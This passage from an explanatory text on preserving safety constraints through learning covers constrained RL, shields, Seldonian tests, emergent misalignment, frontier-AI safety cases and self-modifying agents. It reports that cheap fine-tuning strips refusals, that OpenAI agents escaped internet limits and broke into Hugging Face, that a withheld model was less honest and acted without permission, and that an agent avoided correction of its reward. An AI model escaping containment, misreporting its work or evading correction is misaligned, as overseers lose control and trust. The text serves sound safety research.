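If w is 0.9 and the training step adds 0.3, the result is 1.2 and projection returns it to 1. No value of g can push the weight out of the interval. But if the best weight is 1.4, the program never reaches it. If the best weight lies inside the interval, projection does no harm, because moving from 1.2 to 1 brings w closer to every point between −1 and 1. A convergence proof that relies on the distance to the best weight shrinking therefore still works. The cap on the adaptive controller's estimate, which kept the tilting aircraft below its unstable range, is a projection too.

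A condition can hold now without being an invariant. Suppose a car must not cross a stop line. A car one metre from the line at 20 metres per second satisfies this rule, and breaks it a moment later. The designer has to find a stronger condition that the car can preserve. If d is the distance to the line, v the speed and b the rate at which the brakes slow the car, a suitable one is

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

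The right-hand side is the stopping distance. A car that satisfies this condition can always keep satisfying it by braking, and the car stays behind the line as long as the condition holds.

### Constraints on weights, behaviour and averages

A program can check a constraint on the system's own numbers, such as a limit on the size of a weight, by reading them from memory after every update. Proving that the constraint holds doesn't require information about the outside world.

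Most of the constraints people care about concern behaviour, and proving that they hold requires a model of the environment. Whether the car stops in time depends on its weights, its brakes and the road. Knowing that every weight lies between −1 and 1 doesn't help to calculate a stopping distance. If the designer's value for b is wrong, the proof about the stop line is still mathematically valid, but it doesn't apply to the actual car.

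Other constraints concern averages. Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to bump into something on at most one trip in 100. We can only estimate its bump rate from a sample of trips. After 100 trips without a bump, the true rate could still be close to 3 per cent, since a robot with that rate completes 100 trips without a bump about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 clean trips, and ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Any such guarantee has some probability of being wrong. An update also produces a new policy, and trips made under the old policy are only indirect evidence about the new one.

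### Unsafe policies on the way to a safe one

Researchers often write such problems with a cost as well as a reward at each step, and require the expected total cost J_C to stay at or below a limit d. A common method subtracts ν times the cost from the reward, so that ν acts as a price, and adjusts the price during learning:

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \nu + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\}$$

The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. Under suitable conditions, the policy converges to one that stays within the limit.

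Policies before convergence may violate the constraint. Suppose a robot chooses a speed x, its reward is 4x − x², and its speed must not exceed 1. With a penalty of ν per unit of speed, the best speed is 2 − ν/2. If ν starts at zero and is updated with a step size of 1, the robot's speeds are 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. They converge to 1, but every one of them is over the limit.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, observed the problem in simulated robots. One task was to run in a wide circle while staying inside a safe area narrower than the circle. With an adjustable penalty for violations, the policies usually respected the limit by the end of training. But a four-legged robot's violations shot up around the 350th round, when it learned to run and the penalty couldn't rise fast enough. Starting with a very high penalty kept the simplest robots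 within the limit but could cut their reward substantially. A fixed penalty was hard to choose. At a penalty of 1, the four-legged robot's violations were enormous, and at 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### Limiting each update

Achiam and colleagues' own method, usually called CPO, computes the right price afresh for every update. In each round, the program

1. runs the current policy and records the rewards and costs;
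2. estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much more reward or cost it brings than the policy's usual behaviour;
3. chooses, among policies close to the current one, the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit;
4. takes a step that only lowers the cost, if it can't find such a policy.

With A_C for the cost advantage, the conditions on the new policy π are

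$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \pi_k,\ a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

The new policy has to stay close to the old one because the cost estimate uses the states that the old policy visits. A very different policy would visit other states, about which the data contain little. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the new policy is at most

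$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The excess doesn't accumulate, since each round compares a fresh measurement with the same limit d.

However, the bound can be too loose to be useful. If the cost is at most 1 per step and the discount γ is 0.99, no policy can have a total cost above 100. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the excess is 140, so it rules out no policy. Bringing it down to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that a version with a full guarantee would take very small steps, and they claim only that CPO nearly satisfies constraints. In their experiments, which used networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, CPO did keep the cost close to the limit throughout training. They removed most of the remaining violations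 by adding a safety margin, which counted the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state as a cost.

Later methods mainly made the update simpler or more reliable. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first improves the reward and then projects the policy back towards the permitted set, so that each round has a solution. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) find the best permitted policy without considering whether the network can represent it, then fit the network to that policy. Their bound on violations during training is also approximate. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023 to apply such constraints to language model training, uses the adjustable penalty (a Lagrange multiplier), which has a weaker guarantee.

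### Lyapunov methods

A tighter argument gives every state its own allowance for future cost. Yinlam Chow and colleagues did this in 2018 with a Lyapunov function, a non-negative quantity that must not rise on average. Their function L(s) limits how much cost may still follow from state s, and the policy has to satisfy

$$c(s) + \mathbb{E}\big[L(s')\big] \le L(s) \quad \text{in every state}, \qquad L(s_0) \le d$$

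where c(s) is the immediate cost and s′ is the next state. Adding up the inequality along a run shows that the expected total cost can't exceed L(s₀), and so can't exceed d. Suppose the delivery robot has an allowance of 0.10 bumps left. It may take a shortcut with an immediate risk of 0.04 only if the places where it could end up have an average allowance of at most 0.06. The robot can check this one state at a time, without estimating the cost of whole trips.

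Chow and colleagues calculate L from a policy already known to be safe, and by the same induction every later policy is safe too. This guarantee is exact if the program knows the environment's probabilities and stores a value for each state. It becomes approximate when neural networks estimate these quantities.

Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Lyapunov function in 2017 to keep a simulated pendulum upright while a network learned to balance it. Their program starts with a controller that works near the upright position and a model of the pendulum that includes error margins. It calculates a region in which the Lyapunov function falls even in the worst case within those margins. Experiments inside the region shrink the margins, which lets the region grow. The pendulum never fell, and the method guarantees with high probability that it won't, if its motion is as smooth as the designers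 assume. The program needs a lot of computation because it checks a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system.

### Filtering what the learner proposes

A shield checks each action just before the system carries it out, without constraining the learner as CPO and the Lyapunov methods do. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", and supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then treats the environment as an opponent. It starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and repeatedly removes any state from which every action might lead outside the set, until no such state is left. From each remaining state,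 at least one action is certain to keep the system in the set, and the shield blocks any action that is not.

For the car, the remaining states are those with d at or above the stopping distance. Suppose the car drives at 10 metres per second, the brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and the learner's selected action is to accelerate by 2 metres per second over the next second. The car would travel 11 metres and then need 14.4 metres to stop, a total of 25.4 metres. The shield therefore allows the acceleration if the car is 30 metres from the line, but brakes if it is 24 metres away.

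The weights, the reward and the training method don't appear in this calculation, so the learner can change in any way without affecting the guarantee. In all of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most of them learned faster. But a shielded learner may come to depend on its shield. If the shield makes a car brake when the learner proposes to accelerate, and the program credits the reward for braking to that proposal, the learner has no reason to stop proposing it, and the car becomes dangerous when someone removes the shield.

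The main drawback is that this method needs a model to identify unsafe actions, and the model can be wrong. If ice halves the braking rate, the car that accelerated at 30 metres needs 28.8 metres to stop but has only 19 left. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer addressed this in 2018 with two monitors. One restricts the learner to actions that are safe under the model, according to a computer-checked proof that covers the car's continuous motion. The other compares the observed motion with the model's prediction. When the motion differs from the prediction, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may try actions that the model would have ruled out. This is a sensible response to a wrong model, but it does not guarantee safety.

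Fulton and Platzer later used several candidate models at once, which lets the system choose actions that are safe under every model that still fits the data. A car that allows for both dry and icy roads would need to be at least 39.8 metres from the line to accelerate, compared with 25.4 metres for dry roads alone.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends this to probabilities, assuming only that the true probabilities of each move lie within known ranges. A policy counts as safe if it follows the rule with at least a required probability in the worst case within those ranges. The paper proves that its shield allows every safe policy and no others. The ranges can come from sampled data, in which case the guarantee has a small, stated chance of failing. When little is known about the environment, the ranges are wide and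 the shield forbids a lot. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) extends shielding to safety rules with adjustable parameters.

### Testing a candidate before adopting it

Nobody can write down a model of how every patient responds to a drug, or how every student will do at university. Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a method for such cases in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call algorithms of this type Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The designer defines a quantity g that is positive when a solution behaves badly, and the algorithm a, given data D, must satisfy

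$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The algorithm uses one part of the data to find a promising candidate and the rest only to test it. If a statistical bound from the test data shows with confidence 1 − δ that the candidate is acceptable, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the existing system stays in place.

Suppose that a new dosing rule may harm at most 5 per cent of patients, and that it would have harmed 30 of the 1,000 patients in the test data. The observed rate is 3 per cent. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin that depends on the number n of test cases:

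$$0.03 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the result is 6.9 per cent, and the algorithm rejects the rule. With the same observed rate among 5,000 patients, the result is 4.7 per cent, and the algorithm accepts the rule. The method's main drawback is therefore the amount of data it needs, since even a good candidate fails when there is too little.

Thomas and colleagues applied the method to predictions of university grades for about 43,000 students in Brazil. Standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference within a chosen limit but lost a little accuracy.

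The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the test data, an assumption that can fail if the new system changes people's behaviour. It also covers only one decision, so a program that keeps proposing and testing candidates risks a false pass each time.

### Protecting earlier behaviour with gradient projection

Instead of testing a network after it has changed, a designer can try to prevent the changes that would alter some protected behaviour. Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues proposed this as a remedy for catastrophic forgetting in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2020). If f(x; θ) is the network's output for a protected example x, a small change Δ in the weights has the effect

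$$f(x;\theta+\Delta) \approx f(x;\theta) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\Delta$$

The output stays almost the same if Δ is at right angles to the gradient. The program therefore stores gradients for examples from earlier tasks, turns them into perpendicular directions v_i of length one, and removes those directions from each new training step g:

$$g \leftarrow g - \sum_i (g\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

For example, take a network with two weights, both equal to 1, whose output is their product. The gradient of the output is (1, 1). If the step for a new task is (0.3, 0.1), projection subtracts 0.2 from each component, leaving (0.1, −0.1). The output becomes 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Without projection, it would be 1.43.

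Keeping the protected output almost the same at each step is not enough for an induction, because the formula only describes small changes and small errors add up. If the program takes ten such steps with the same stored gradient, the weights become 2 and 0, and the protected output falls from 1 to 0.

In Farajtabar and colleagues' experiments, networks that learned several versions of a handwritten-digit task in a row forgot less with projection than with ordinary training. Projection needs extra memory, because each stored gradient contains one number for every weight in the network. Protecting 200 examples in a model with 7 billion weights would mean storing 1.4 trillion numbers. Each protected example also removes a direction in which the network could still learn.

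Researchers now apply the idea to language models, using a few important directions instead of a long list of examples. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply orthogonal projection to safety training, which can reduce a model's other abilities. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the refusal of harmless requests with a method that removes directions linked to refusal from some training updates. Its theorem shows that, to a first approximation and under a condition on the gradients, one projected step increases the preference for refusing less than the same step without projection. The theorem doesn't establish what happens over a whole training run.

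### Refusals as trained tendencies

Developers train a language model until it is very likely to refuse to explain how to make a poison. This tendency depends on billions of weights, and there is usually no proof that it will survive the next training step. Companies often add a filter for dangerous outputs, which works much like a shield. But the filter is typically another trained network, because nobody has a model of the world that predicts which sentences will lead to harm.

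Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can easily remove such a tendency. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, raised its share of harmful answers from about 2 per cent to about 89 per cent. Fine-tuning it on an ordinary set of harmless instructions raised the share from about 5 to 32 per cent, although nothing in the data was aimed at safety. The weakness wasn't specific to that model, which is long out of date. *GradShield* (2026) cites a later finding that 100 carefully chosen examples from harmless datasets can push a model towards harmful behaviour.

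A possible reason is that refusal has a simple internal mechanism. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction in the activations largely controls whether the model refuses. If so, training can weaken refusal just by disturbing that direction, and ordinary training data contain few examples that would restore it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

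In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The resulting model gave harmful answers, including advice to commit crimes, to questions unrelated to programming. Its answers were harmful 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a larger set of 48. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone can't explain it.

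Betley and colleagues named the phenomenon emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, with reward hacking, and even with data whose individual examples look harmless. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes three main explanations. One is that narrow training strengthens a "misaligned persona" already in the model. Another attributes the misalignment to the intent or context that the data imply, and a third to properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, partly because each account rests on different models and data.

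Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the persona explanation on one model with 14 billion weights. He gave the model identical responses under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded the differences in its activations. Across four unrelated subjects, the differences lay largely along the same few directions before any harmful training. He then fine-tuned the model while removing those directions from its activations at every step. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share to as much as 45.4 per cent.

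This is good evidence that the directions matter in that model, but weaker evidence for a practical remedy, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. Nadaf also couldn't reproduce Betley and colleagues' contrast in the model's answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the "security course" version.

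When Nadaf projected the same directions out of the weight gradient instead of the activations, misalignment stayed at about 27 per cent. Editing the weights after training didn't remove the tendency towards misalignment either. Apparently, other changes to the weights can produce the same shift in activations, so blocking some weight changes doesn't protect the behaviour.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the broad effect, but found no run that achieved this. However, they could use the model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A developer might use such predictions to decide what to test.

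### Tests of fine-tuning that preserves safety

Many researchers are trying to make fine-tuning less damaging. *RefusalGuard* (2026) protects the parts of a model's internal representation that produce refusals while the rest adapts. In tests on several model families, it preserved refusals far better than the comparison methods, and the models remained about as useful. It requires control over the fine-tuning. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a defence that the developer applies before customers fine-tune the model on data the developer may never see. It disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training and weakens the effect of harmful gradients, so that later training should have less influence.

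Such defences work against the attacks and models tested, but this doesn't establish an invariant that holds under every possible update. Domingues and colleagues reviewed remedies for emergent misalignment and found that they reduce it without removing it. Some remedies only hide it, so the model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a particular cue appears in the conversation.

The tests are also unreliable. Most studies of emergent misalignment ask at most a few dozen questions and use another language model to score the answers. Different judges can score the same answers quite differently, and a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. Domingues and colleagues built a larger benchmark, EMERGE, with 3,202 test items for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. It compares each model before and after fine-tuning,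 leaves out questions close to the training topic, and measures loss of ability separately. For 12 of the 13 training sets, they trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment.

In experiments on eight open models, two fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A developer who tracks only the overall rate could miss a large rise in deception if another problem became rarer. The experiments included only one training run for each combination of model and data, so some differences may be due to chance.

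### Safety cases for training runs

A developer who has no proof that each update preserves a constraint can still be required to give reasons for continuing. These reasons can take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as a way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

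In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI had reason to act after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and another agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot in September.

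*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes the three technical parts of the guidelines. To train for good behaviour, developers should clean up the training tasks and penalise models for exploiting flaws in them. The programs that score a model shouldn't see its written reasoning, since the model could learn to make that reasoning look innocent. To contain the model, developers should test the sandbox, the closed environment it runs in, by having versions of the model try to escape. They should also monitor the model's actions during training and keep records that no one can alter. The guidelines do not cover how a company uses a model internally or releases it.

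The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and each be able to veto the run. The article also says that the run should pause automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alarm in time.

Containment resembles a shield because a closed network limits what an agent can do, however its weights have changed. It also has a shield's weakness, as September's gap in the internet restrictions showed. Monitoring can stop a run after a violation and let the developers return to an earlier version, but unlike an invariant, it doesn't prevent the violation.

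In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the list but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if something prevents it. The same post quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release. The model had performed worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Some of the model's safe tendencies had weakened while its developers improved it by their usual methods.

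In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company considers training without live internet access the responsible approach for frontier models and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment.

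OpenAI had also signed agreements with four outside assessors two days earlier. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, plans to spend four months examining claims that a safety case would need. These include claims that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

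## Keeping a constraint when the system edits its own update rule

Projection, shields and outside reviews all depend on something the learner can't change, but a system that edits its own code may be able to change it. The induction behind exact guarantees then loses a premise, because it covers only one update rule and the system may replace that rule.

Suppose the program that keeps a weight between −1 and 1 can edit its own instructions, and it deletes the projection step. If the weight is 0.9 at the time, the constraint still holds immediately after the edit. But if the next training step adds 0.3, the weight becomes 1.2.

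The folding argument suggests a repair. The program and its edits together form one larger fixed rule, which acts on a state that includes the program's text. The induction works for this larger rule if the designer finds a strong enough condition, just as the car needed a condition on its stopping distance. For the weight, the condition has three parts:

- The weight is between −1 and 1.
- The current update rule keeps any such weight in that interval, whatever data arrive.
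- The acceptance rule adopts an edit only if all three parts will still hold afterwards.

If nothing can edit the acceptance rule, it takes the place of the fixed update rule, and the designer can check it once. If the system can edit the acceptance rule, the rule has to evaluate its own replacement. In either case, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will keep a weight in range, so an acceptance rule that never accepts an edit that breaks the constraint must also reject some edits that would keep it.

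### Rewriting only after a proof

The strictest acceptance rule demands a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines* (2003), described a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved the rewrite useful. Its original software contains axioms, the assumptions from which its proofs start. They describe the hardware, the software itself, the environment as far as the designers know it, and a utility function such as total future reward. A program can contain a description of itself without circularity, as Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, points out. A proof searcher then works through possible proofs until it establishes, for some new program, that

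$$U(\text{switch to the new program now}) \;>\; U(\text{carry on with the present one})$$

where U is expected utility. The right-hand side includes everything that the present program might still discover by searching for longer.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per hour and has 100 hours left. It finds a rewrite that would earn 1.2 per hour but delete its proof searcher. Switching now is worth 120. The machine's axioms imply that one more hour of searching has an even chance of finding a rewrite worth 1.5 per hour, and that the first rewrite will still be available if the search fails. Waiting is then worth 1 + 99 × 1.35, or about 135. If the axioms are consistent, the machine can't prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine adopts is globally optimal, not just better than the program it replaces.

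This optimality is relative to the axioms, so if they describe the world wrongly, a rewrite can be provably useful and still do harm. The proof protects a separate safety constraint only if breaking that constraint lowers the utility. In practice, the main difficulty is finding proofs at all. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the obstacle is obtaining an adequate model of a complex learning system and a proof about changes to it, not randomness, since axioms can include probabilities.

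### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A rewrite may replace the proof searcher, and the new program then decides on all later rewrites. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), studied agents that approve successors built like themselves, so the design repeats like a tile. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, for such an agent, trusting a successor means formally proving that whatever the successor concludes will be true. A theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955 limits such proofs.

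Let T be a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

This means that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it also proves. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to its axioms. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove P. This is equivalent to proving its own consistency, because any contradiction between T and "P is false" would give a proof of P in T. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent, so T proves P.

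Suppose a robot is designing a faster successor, and both act only when they have a proof in T that an action is safe. The robot can prove that its successor will follow this rule. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it must also prove "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. It would have to work through the successor's decisions in advance, so there would be little point in building a faster machine. A Gödel machine seems to face the same problem whenever the value of a rewrite depends on what the new program will accept later.

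One partial solution is to give the first robot stronger axioms, namely T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true. This robot can trust a successor that uses T, but the successor can't trust a copy of itself. With n levels of such assumptions, the design lasts for n rewrites. Another approach, parametric polymorphism, leaves the number of remaining levels unspecified, so the successor can reason in the same way with one level fewer. An agent of this kind can always build another like itself, according to *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*. The basic version works for agents that look for a good enough action, and a later version works for agents that improve on a fallback plan, but neither finds the best plan.

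An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need a proof that its successor is right. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025), where they ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to change its own decision rule.

Some agents would gain by rewriting themselves. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay gains 45 dollars on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that decides at that point refuses. Before the toss, that agent would gain by rewriting itself to pay.

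An agent that follows updateless decision theory always does what it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance, so it can follow through without rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent which chooses its whole policy this way never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that rewards depend only on outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is an equally good one that produces the same behaviour without it.

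Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this agent makes all its decisions at once and so has no later self to trust. An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a green or red button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. Pressing green both times earns 10 dollars, red both times earns 5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent thinks the chance that its other press is green is below one third, it presses red. The proof for such agents has to assume that problems of this kind don't arise, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They go on to look for weaker assumptions, and present all their results as sketches.

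### Which agents keep their goals

A Gödel machine evaluates rewrites by a utility function written into its axioms. An agent that can edit its utility function may evaluate the edit in more than one way. Tom Everitt and colleagues compared three kinds of agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

Consider a robot whose present utility is 1 for each parcel it sorts, and which sorts ten parcels an hour. It could rewrite its utility function so that standing still is worth 100 an hour. The three agents value this choice as follows:

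| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later self to follow | Value per hour if it keeps its goal | Value per hour if it rewrites it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The later utility function | The later utility function | 10 | 100 |
| Ignorant | The present utility function | The present utility function | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | The present utility function | The later utility function | 10 | 0 |

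The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent wrongly expects to go on sorting parcels, so it has no reason to avoid the rewrite and may make it by accident. Only the realistic agent foresees that its later self would stand still, and it counts the unsorted parcels as a loss. Everitt and his co-authors prove that an ideal realistic agent never makes a change that is harmful as measured by its current utility function, if its utility and beliefs don't depend on the modification. Such an agent therefore keeps a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one, like the grid-world agent that avoided the user who would have corrected its reward.

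Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak examined four flaws in agents that can modify themselves in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2021): sometimes choosing a slightly inferior action, having slightly wrong values, having an inaccurate model of the world, and discounting the future at the wrong rate. The misalignment caused by the first flaw can grow exponentially over time, while the misalignment caused by the other three doesn't grow.

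Discounting can lead a nearly optimal agent to accept a rewrite of itself that later destroys all its reward. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 per step, multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay, and sometimes accepts an option whose total value is up to 0.01 below the best. A rewrite that destroys all its reward after 66 steps lowers the discounted total by at most 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, which is just under 0.01, so the agent may accept it. The rewrite also removes the agent's later choices. Without self-modification, the same agent would do little harm, because it would choose again at step 66 and stay within 0.01 of the best option from then on.

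### Five axes and the reachable family

Real systems rarely work out the consequences of an edit in advance. They try it on a limited set of examples, and edits that help on those examples may not help elsewhere. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when a system that selects its own edits in this way can still learn. They divide the possible edits into five axes:

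| Axis | Example of an edit | Effect on the predictors within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Another optimiser or step size | Changes how the system searches a given set |
| Representational | New features or a retrieval memory | Usually enlarges the set |
| Architectural | More layers or a separate planner | Enlarges the set if the new structure can compute more |
| Substrate | A machine with less memory | Matters if it changes what the system can compute or store |
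| Metacognitive | Another rule for choosing edits | Determines which of the other edits take place |

Learning depends on the reachable family, which contains every predictor the system could arrive at under its own rule for accepting edits. The capacity, or VC dimension, of this family measures its size as the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. Suppose a system labels points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign once, so it can label two points in all four ways, but it can't label three points positive, negative, positive. The family of such polynomials therefore has a capacity of 2, and each further degree adds 1. With 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, even ones chosen by coin toss. A system that adds a degree whenever its fit improves may therefore end up fitting its examples perfectly without being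 able to predict new ones.

Wang and colleagues prove that the system can learn from any source of data if and only if the capacity of the reachable family has a finite limit. Here, "can learn" means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, a single number of examples is enough for every possible source.

If the capacity is finite, this is a standard result of learning theory. If it is unlimited, then for any number m of examples there are 2m inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If these inputs are equally likely and each is labelled by a coin toss, then after m examples the learner has seen at most half of them and can only guess the rest. Its average error is at least 25 per cent, although some predictor in the family makes no errors.

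Limiting the capacity of each version of the system separately isn't enough. A version with a single fixed predictor has a capacity of zero, but if edits can lead to any predictor, the reachable family has unlimited capacity. Changing the optimiser doesn't fix this. Even with a finite limit, learning can fail if an edit removes too much memory. Rules of the form "positive from k upwards" have a capacity of 1, but Wang and colleagues show that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't learn k when k can be any whole number.

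### Learning beyond the limit

Structural risk minimisation, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis described in the 1970s, learns over families of predictors with unlimited capacity. It arranges the predictors into a series of growing families and chooses the one with the lowest sum of training error and a capacity penalty. With polynomials of every degree, it eventually gets close to the accuracy of any particular polynomial. But the number of examples it needs depends on the polynomial, so nobody can state the number in advance. The theorem by Wang and colleagues therefore rules out a uniform guarantee, but a weaker one remains possible. Their acceptance rule lets the capacity limit rise with the amount of data, which they describe as a series of separate guarantees.

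Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks had enough capacity to fit completely random labels, yet the same networks classified new photographs well after training on real labels. Wang and colleagues accept that implicit regularisation, favourable biases and well-behaved data let large models generalise. They claim only that a system which keeps adding capacity can't rely on these to guarantee generalisation for every source of data. The theorem is therefore a poor predictor of whether a given large model will generalise.

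### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule with two conditions. The new version must lie within a fixed family whose capacity is at most K, and it must do clearly better on a separate set of validation cases:

$$\hat R(\text{new}) \;\le\; \hat R(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau), \qquad \varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here R̂ is the error rate on n validation cases, τ is the smallest improvement worth having, and ε is a radius. With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation error of every predictor in the family is within ε of its true error R. The formula for ε leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is 1, a capacity of 10, 10,000 validation cases and a 5 per cent risk give

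$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{10 + 3.0}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.036$$

The proof that each accepted edit is a real improvement takes one line:

$$R(\text{new}) \le \hat R(\text{new}) + \varepsilon \le \hat R(\text{old}) - \varepsilon - \tau \le R(\text{old}) - \tau$$

The first and last steps use the radius, and the middle step uses the acceptance rule. Because the radius covers the whole family at once, the system can reuse the validation cases for any number of edits, even if earlier results influence later proposals. The designer must fix the family, the capacity limit and the thresholds before anyone looks at those cases.

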